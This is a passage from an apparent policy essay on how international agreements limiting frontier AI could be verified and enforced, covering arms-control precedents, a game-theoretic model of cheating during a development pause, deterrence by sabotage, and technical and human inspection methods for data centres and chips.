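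The record is more mixed than NIPP suggests. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran after inspectors reported its violations. But the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 missile treaty and did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay like that would be very long for an AI agreement because the technology changes so quickly.

### When inspection reveals too much

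Although detecting cheating is valuable, rivals rarely accept as much inspection as it requires. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors may also learn things that help their government in a war or an arms race. They add that fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

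Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The arming state has to be open enough that it would probably get caught if it cheated, but not so open that the monitoring state would prefer to exploit what it has learned. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, there would be no maximum and an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

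They test this on three periods. In one, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors in the years before the American invasion of 2003. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Full inspection would have shown that the programmes were suspended, but it would also have shown his enemies how to reach him.

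Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty succeeded after they reduced the demand to inspections at one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

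Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. Hostility or domestic politics might have prevented some agreements anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. But the cases are varied, and the documents show officials worrying about this trade-off.

AI data centres are large and few, which makes inspection easier. But one building may hold the work of a company, a hospital and an intelligence agency, and the same chips can switch between them within minutes. The more secrets a site holds besides the activity under inspection, the harder it is to check compliance without exposing them. An outside inspectorate that reported only whether a state had complied would help, if both sides trusted it. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier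 inspection teams.

One of their footnotes describes a trade-off that also applies to a compute cap. The interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Outside observation might then have been enough to verify compliance, because inspectors would not have had to tell a tractor from a tank, but the cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A compute cap covers civilian and military AI alike, so it also makes verification easier at a cost to the civilian economy, though on a smaller scale.

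The severity of the trade-off can also change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest sometimes make arms control possible because they make a rival less predictable. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. The second pattern seems more relevant to the United States and China, whose relations have included plenty of suspicion.

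### Why a pause gets harder to police

Coe and Vaynman include the danger of exposed secrets but treat the cost of inspectors and equipment as negligible next to the cost of war. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), counts the cost of monitoring but leaves out the danger of exposed secrets. Its main contribution is to show how the amount of monitoring needed could rise during a pause.

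It has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, not six. This is because the follower learns from the leader as well as doing its own research, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. If its own research runs at a constant speed a, learning closes a share d of the gap each month, and the gap is G, the catch-up time is

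T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d.

In the numerical version, the follower's own research also speeds up. Learning closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fits the other values to them, so these percentages are not measurements.

If both countries pause but keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months, each country's research capacity doubles every year, because quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A follower that cheats after two years starts from the same capability as on the first day, but with four times the research capacity, and catches up in 5.74 months. The leader's response window, the time it has to act on the follower's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive, has roughly halved, although an observer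 comparing the two countries' best systems would see no change in the gap.

Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one advances, in which case it gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, a race is worth 1.0, and pausing while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

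A party that secretly advances gains 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) if it succeeds and loses 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) if the victim detects the advance and restarts. To deter this, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

That chance depends on how long inspectors have. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383 / w, so halving the window doubles the rate of findings that monitoring has to produce.

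The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
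|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.00, so the agreement is still slightly better than a race at month 18 but worse at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower.

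The parties could also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it. Gan estimates that this would lower the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. A window of 5.44 months is enough, and cooperation holds until month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months, and cooperation holds until month 31.8, when the game stops applying. By then, about four months of Gan's 36-month pause remain, which is too little time for a cheater to catch up before the leader is due to restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the necessary window is nearly 14 months and the agreement never starts.

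The closing date also comes earlier if the leader reacts slowly. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

### What this means for Plan A

The five-year pause in Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, would outlast all of these closing dates. Lengthening Gan's pause would not help in the basic example, because the closing date depends on the shrinking window, not on when the pause is due to end. Extrapolating from Gan's catch-up times suggests that a longer pause would fail after roughly three years, even if monitoring cost half as much.

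Gan presents this as a test that Plan A has to pass and does not predict that it will fail. The example also doesn't match Plan A exactly, because its countries pause when AI can first automate machine learning engineering. Plan A's pause comes later, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and monitoring would have had several years to improve by then.

The parties could make the window shrink more slowly by limiting chip production. In this model, it shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a complete freeze on compute would keep it constant. This is another argument for the limits on chip production in MIRI's draft.

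The similarity of the two countries also matters. If Chris McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the problem would be harder. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the first day. In that case, no agreement could start at the basic cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost.

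When rivals are exactly equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the outcome depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if it requires only six, cooperation never starts.

### How far to trust the model

The specific months depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the basic closing date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The more general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, does not depend on these values.

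The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the race to the final milestone, even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless its temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack or for political pressure.

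A 32% chance of detection also means that a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time. The risk of detection may be enough to deter a calculating government, but it would not reassure a leader who suspected that the rival was reckless or had miscalculated. Adding Coe and Vaynman's problem to the model would make the closing dates earlier, because governments would accept less monitoring than they could afford if inspectors could expose military secrets.

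Even a well-designed agreement leaves mutual racing as a second equilibrium, in which neither country gains by changing course alone. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the chance of detection is exactly 32%, complying is the best choice only for a country that is certain its rival will comply too. Suppose the parties pay for a 45% chance instead, which they could afford at the start of the pause. If the rival complies, cheating is then worth 2.21 and complying 2.5. If the rival cheats, complying is worth 0.78 and cheating 1.0. Complying is therefore the better choice if the rival is at least 0.22 / (0.29 + 0.22), or 43%, likely to comply. Parties that want a stable agreement should buy more monitoring than the minimum, but they still need some trust.

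Greater danger can make cooperation easier or harder in the model. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone were above 34% instead of 20%, even a successful secret advance would be worth less than a mutual pause, so neither country would be tempted to cheat. But if a race is dangerous enough, a country whose rival cheats may prefer to stay paused, and its threat to restart is then not credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

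The benefit of pausing depends on what happens afterwards. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, but only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI as well. If it cannot, the chance is still 79%. An agreement that did not cover the period after the pause might therefore achieve much less than its parties hoped.

### What rivals know about each other

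In Gan's model, better information always helps because it only reveals cheating. Inspectors would also learn how capable each side is, and this knowledge can make a race more dangerous if the agreement fails. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety.

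"Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" compares what happens when states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rivals'. When states know both and find that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little chance of winning. When they find that they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Open knowledge is usually safer than secrecy, but it is more dangerous in very decisive races between hostile states.

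In the extreme case where the smallest lead guarantees victory, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by the hostility between the states, up to a maximum of 1. The gap and hostility each range from 0 to 1 in this example. If hostility is 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 50%, so the technology causes a disaster half the time. A gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of only 10%.

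Secrecy can also be dangerous, because it can lead a country to overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about it. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviets' four. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 also sped up a race, in which the Americans were only four months behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and they could have other explanations, such as alarm at the satellite's military implications.

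The states in their model have no agreement and no inspectors, so we cannot use it to judge whether verification is a good idea, but it does suggest that inspectors' reports should be narrow. Inspectors who confirmed that nobody had exceeded the cap, without ranking the parties' research teams, would provide most of the reassurance while creating less temptation to sprint. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off supports the same conclusion.

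A leader may do better to offer a laggard discoveries than information about its own capabilities. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from GovAI, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard complies because cheating would end the sharing. If the United States offered China valuable AI for medicine or energy in this way, it would raise L in the deterrence condition without threatening anyone. However, such applications can be hard to separate from general AI progress, and the leader would have to keep making discoveries worth sharing.

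### Does a violation need punishment?

The violations discussed so far have been deliberate, but Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most treaty violations are not. In their view, states usually mean to keep their treaties, and fail because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or administrative ability, or because change takes time. The remedies are clearer rules, technical help and regular discussion. Penalties are costly, governments seldom use them, and they do little for a state that is unable to comply.

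Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attribute most good compliance to treaties that demand little. They argue that deeper cooperation gives a state more to gain by cheating, so deterring it takes a greater punishment. Advice and reminders can be enough for an undemanding treaty, but probably not for one that makes rivals give up something valuable.

Both accounts would apply to a compute cap, though to different parties. A small country that failed to register a university's chips would most likely need an explanation and some technical help, as might a large one whose company had misread a rule about post-training. Those remedies would not be enough for a secret American or Chinese project to build a much stronger system, and the risk of such a project decides whether the other country would join. Limits on frontier AI are about as deep as cooperation gets, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are the better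 guide to the agreement's most important clauses.

Ambiguity still makes punishment harder. Suppose that a compliant country has a chance f of facing the penalty by mistake. Compliance is then worth −f × L on average instead of 0, and the deterrence condition becomes

p ≥ (g + f × L) / (g + L).

With g = 3, L = 2 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 60% to 64%. Heavier penalties also mean that false alarms do more harm to states that comply, so a state that does not trust the inspectors may refuse to join. Chayes and Chayes's recommendations are useful here even if one rejects their account of motives. A duty to explain an odd finding within a few days would let an honest state clear itself. The deadline would have to be short, because a dishonest state would keep cheating in the meantime.

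### Reputation, sanctions and restarting

The mildest penalty is a loss of reputation. A government that breaks a public agreement will find it harder to get others to trust it in the next one. This penalty deters cheating best when states expect to make many more agreements and gain little from breaking any single one. It would be a weak deterrent to a government that believed superintelligence would soon end its need for partners.

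Economic sanctions can be stronger, but they are slow and depend on other countries taking part. The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so each would have to organise its own against the other, at great cost to its economy. Sanctions are therefore more plausible against smaller parties, or against a company that has broken the rules.

In Gan's model, a country responds to cheating by resuming development, which has the advantage of not needing an outside body's approval. But a country can restart quickly only if it has kept its chips, staff and plans ready, and that readiness would also help it to cheat. If both sides had destroyed their chips, neither could break out quickly or respond to a breakout. Restarting also hurts the country that does it, because it brings back the race both wanted to avoid. A more limited response, such as restoring the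 capability gap and then pausing again, might be a more credible threat, but Gan's model does not allow for it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most forceful response is to stop the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has little reason to start one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that such a regime may be the default, and that the threat of sabotage alone might lead states to restrain themselves.

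Sabotage would remove the gain from a detected violation, rather than add a punishment as sanctions and most other penalties do. In principle, this could deter a government that expected to win everything by cheating. It could also support an agreement by giving the other parties a way to respond when a violator was too far ahead for them to catch up by restarting their own AI development.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be clear or credible enough to deter cheating. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence relied on unmistakable attacks and nearly certain retaliation. AI development has no obvious point at which rivals would find it intolerable, and a state may be unable to tell whether its project was sabotaged, or by whom. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not set a rival back for long. If a project could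 recover within weeks, the threat would do little to reduce the gain from cheating.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress may also be hard to see. A government may act too late if it underestimates that progress, or attack a harmless project if it overestimates it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states would not stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to add measures that make their reaction less destabilising. This is a strong reason to plan for sabotage, but a weaker reason to rely on it.

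In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing because it slows both sides, but they warn that it may not last. If large AI projects become well protected against covert interference and cyberattacks, only the threat of a military strike would remain as a deterrent, and a crisis over a training run could then start a war.

Threats of sabotage also undermine inspection. A party's list of declared chip sites would help rivals detect a secret advance, but they could also use it to choose targets. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have good reason to leave some of its data centres off the list. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a similar worry helps explain why the 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors regular access to Iran's civilian plants but not to its military bases.

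## How compliance could be checked

Verification goes further than transparency because it has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. A company can be transparent by publishing a safety report, but a rival government cannot tell from the report whether the company left anything out. The government would need a way to test the company's claims itself.

Domestic inspection would not satisfy a rival country. American officials may be sure that an American company keeps the rules, but Chinese officials would wonder whether the company and the American government were working together. Ordinary computer security offers little help, because it usually assumes that the customer can trust someone, such as the chip's manufacturer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a foreign inspector has to allow for chip designers, manufacturers,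 cloud providers and users colluding at their government's request.

Spying is hard to separate from verification. Inspectors have a right to the information they collect and spies do not, but arms control treaties have long relied on both. Several American and Soviet treaties accepted that each side would watch the other by satellite, and forbade interference with this monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, found ten such clauses in Uppsala University's arms control database, all in treaties between two countries.

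### A violator with billions to spend

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a state that might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and billions more on hiding it. Scher and Thiergart want checks that make a violation harder by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

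A check that works by making cheating expensive may be enough to deter a company with shareholders, but not a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating. An agreement between the United States and China should therefore assume that either side might cheat despite the expense. Most other countries have neither the money nor the chips to cheat on that scale, so simpler checks would probably be enough for them.

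Baker and colleagues aim to detect only large violations, which use thousands of AI chips over several months. MIRI's draft agreement would cover clusters of 16 chips, so even if their methods worked perfectly, they would leave much of that draft unverified.

### Four claims to check

In the process that Baker and colleagues describe, an organisation first declares which large clusters it owns and how it used them. Inspectors then have to establish that:

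- the declared work really happened as described
- the declared work complied with the rules
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- nobody has large clusters that they failed to declare

A state that wants to cheat will choose the route most likely to succeed, so a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden clusters. The state would use a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of detection, which is half the chance needed to deter cheating in the earlier example, where the gain was 3 and the penalty was 2.

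Several checks on the same route can help. If three methods each have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden cluster and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Because the calculation depends on independence, Baker and colleagues look for methods that have little in common.

### Six layers

They group these methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle check all four claims alone.

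| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | What covers its weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip used | Owners cannot tamper with the chips unnoticed | Taps and sensors, which do not rely on the chip's honesty |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Both sides trust the devices and can read the traffic | Chip records, and repeating some of the declared work |
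| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Inspectors know what the declared work should look like | Chip records and taps, which are more precise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Enough people know of a violation and dare to report it | Technical layers, which work even if few people know |
| Interviews | Staff's answers and inconsistencies between them | People struggle to keep up a shared lie | Technical layers, for the same reason |
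| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems, human sources | Agencies are capable and others believe them | Inspections whose results other parties can confirm |

Features built into chips offer the closest view of what the chips are doing. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed secret data into a program they have both examined and receive only the result. Several companies already sell chips with versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But in 2024 alone, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

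Taps and sensors are separate from the chips, so engineers could add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. The strongest taps would still require changes to the equipment that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world instead. Sensors are simpler than taps but less precise. Putting one on every chip would require millions of sensors. Using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

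The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, because governments already run whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence agencies. They work best on large projects, where more people could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 76% (1 − 0.995²⁸⁷). With 50 people, it would be about 22%. A state can vet and watch its staff, so the real chances could be lower, and they will fall further as AI takes over more of the work.

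These layers also protect the technical ones. For instance, compromising a chip's design would normally involve people in several departments, any of whom might reveal it.

### Following one claim through the process

Suppose a government claims that a data centre with 10,000 H100s trained no system above a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP last month.

The operator first declares its chips and keeps a confidential register of everything they do. For each training run, the register includes the code, the data and saved versions of the unfinished model, so that someone else could repeat part of the run. Scher and Thiergart thought operators could set up such registers within a year.

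Inspectors then visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras and controls at the exits so that no one can remove chips unnoticed. This needs no new technology, but the government has to let foreign inspectors into the building.

Inspectors can use the chip count to calculate how much computing the site could have done. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the site's 10,000 chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. One run at the cap would have used less than 4% of that, so inspectors have to account for more than 96% of the site's capacity before they can rule out such a run.

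| Chips on the site | Share of a month's capacity used by one run at a cap of 10²⁴ | At a cap of 10²⁵ | At a cap of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | More than 100% | More than 100% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 39% | More than 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 39% |

A low cap is therefore much harder to verify by this accounting than a high one, especially at large sites. Honest operators can also find it hard to match the operations they declare to those their chips performed. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

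Inspectors also need evidence of what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording a chip's power use while it does approved work and later looking for departures from that pattern. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this by recording the electrical current of one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

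These results are excellent for a laboratory test, but at the same false-alarm rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a real system would have to combine readings from many chips. Kimpson also found that a flawed recording of the approved work can leave the monitor unable to detect unapproved work, without any warning. He did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it. He describes two other tests from 2026 in which classifiers learned from examples to recognize AI training. They were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but did much worse against some attempts to disguise the training.

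To check the declared work independently, inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If 4% of the pieces are false and repeating a false piece always exposes it, the chance of missing every false piece after 75 checks is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%, however long the original run was. Inspectors therefore need far less computing power than the operator. However, Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to recognise records fabricated to pass such a test.

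Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to avoid much of this accounting. The operator divides its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Large training runs normally need fast connections between thousands of chips, but answering users' questions in text does not. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the slow connections would hamper permitted services that use images or video, and better distributed training methods could make the limits less effective.

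Whether this is enough depends on the cap. A group of 128 H100s at full speed would take about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only three months to perform 10²⁴. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would still have to look inside each group, but any unapproved run above 10²² FLOP would be a violation. Plan A and the conditional treaty allow large training runs, so inspectors would have the harder task of establishing what kind of training took place.

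If the evidence remains unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly strong responses. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate one part of the site, demand closer monitoring, and finally require a temporary shutdown.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors could confirm everything about a declared site and still miss a secret one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

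Tracking new chips would not help find those that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI identified the data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments with customs records and intelligence agencies should do better. But even if they missed only 1% of the chips, they would miss about 200,000. If those were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half, though a state would find it hard to hide so many in one place.

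Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. They think governments could keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones even if dangerous systems came to need much less compute. Efforts to find hidden chips would fail first, because a small cluster can fit in an ordinary building. Yet the proposals mainly address monitoring known chips. As algorithms improve, this gap will widen unless governments make a thorough inventory early, while the chips that matter are still in large clusters.

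### Data centres and weapons

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is the most optimistic of the three long studies. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme has only two main requirements. Engineers would install simple devices used only for verification in data centres, and the parties would build a data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could test confidential material without revealing it.

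Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic about checking AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, than in data centres. A drone moves, whereas a data centre stays in one place and its owner can agree to let inspectors watch it. They also expect severe political resistance to detailed checks on weapons. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for military AI, but also suggests that the dead zone need not include the data centres where companies train frontier systems.

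The "few years" begin only when governments make the serious effort. Baker and colleagues found that in early 2025 most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. The largest grants they mention for the relevant hardware were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of the cost of the data centres the hardware would monitor.

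### When the agreement limits research

MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better training methods, where inspectors would have much less to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), by the draft's first author, Scher, cites Barnett's finding that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s, which is half the size at which the draft would require a cluster to move to a monitored site. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so people who want to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

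Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers is a reasonable estimate of how many matter. He lists 28 possible measures, including these:

- financial rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American scheme that has paid over $2 billion since 2010 to people who report breaches of securities law
- full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
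- AI systems that read a company's code and report only whether it contains forbidden research
- international search warrants, perhaps with approval from a judge whom the host country has accepted

None of these checks could catch everyone. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 90% cut would reduce the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to about 12%. It would then take about 21 years, rather than two, for a compute cap to allow systems ten times as strong as intended. Progress would probably slow by less, since the remaining researchers could pursue the best ideas first and AI could do some of the work. But even imperfect restrictions could make a cap last considerably longer.

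These measures would place many people who had done nothing wrong under close surveillance. Scher accepts that some of his measures may prove undesirable. They include research into better lie detectors, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because governments could abuse the technology. Scher also leaves open which research a treaty would ban, and auditors could not check compliance until that was decided.

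### A detector that answered one question

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried several nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. As Fujimoto and Benz describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts developed equipment that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, without exposing the warhead's design.

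The arrangement included inspectors as well as the detector. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

No physical measurement shows whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon and one that could not are both long lists of numbers. Researchers are trying to work out what these numbers mean, but Fujimoto and Benz think the researchers' methods are not yet reliable enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

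An electrical sensor may show that a chip is training a model, and a slow connection may show that the chip can't be part of a large training run, but neither shows whether the model is dangerous. Governments that care most about verification therefore have a reason to prefer compute caps to capability limits. Inspectors could use Confidential Computing to confirm that the model they are testing is the one a company released. Scher and Thiergart think this problem is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though existing chips may not be secure enough to rely on. Inspectors would also need to know which tests to run, and that may take longer to work out.

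### Inspectors and their pay

An AI inspectorate would have to compete with companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, which already drives away experienced people.

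The total cost would be modest. Paying 200 engineers $1 million a year each would cost $200 million annually, about the price of 6,700 H100s. It may be harder to persuade an international organisation to pay some staff ten times as much as others, or to persuade companies to show their code to people who might later work for a competitor. Many tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals, don't need a frontier engineer. AI could do some of the rest. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, but are unsure when such systems will be reliable enough.

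In nearly all past treaties between two countries, each side inspected the other, while about half of the treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors. The United States and China could therefore begin by using their own staff to inspect each other. For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that monitors sites remotely and sends inspectors when it detects something unusual. They want some inspections to start automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse one another. No state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a surprise inspection. Automatic triggers would need to produce far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's monitor did, or inspectors would spend all their time investigating them. The organisation would also have to revise its procedures every year or two as the technology changed.

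### What exists in late 2026

The methods that are ready are mostly the intrusive ones.

| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site visits, seals, cameras and interviews | In use under other treaties |
| Whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies | In use, though not designed for an AI agreement |
| Confidential Computing in chips | On sale and tried in a pilot, but probably not secure against a powerful state |
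| Electrical sensors that recognise training | Tested in laboratories |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | A design that could use existing network equipment |
| Repeating declared work to check it | Published methods, still in development |
| Meters and off switches built into chips | In development |
| A data centre that rival states both trust | A proposal |
| A full set of checks on AI research | A list of candidates |

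*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes many monitoring methods as feasible, but it lists on-chip meters, proof that a training run happened as declared, and hardware off switches among the technologies that still need research. It considers these technologies the most necessary for a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that secure chip mechanisms were at least two years away, and those two years have now passed. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers prototype and pilot devices, then invite the best available experts to attack them, and only then mass-produce them. This process has barely begun for laboratory sensors. A government that wanted to verify an agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on people, and let foreign inspectors see more of its data centres than it would have to if the devices were ready.

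## Who would take part, and how AI companies could coordinate

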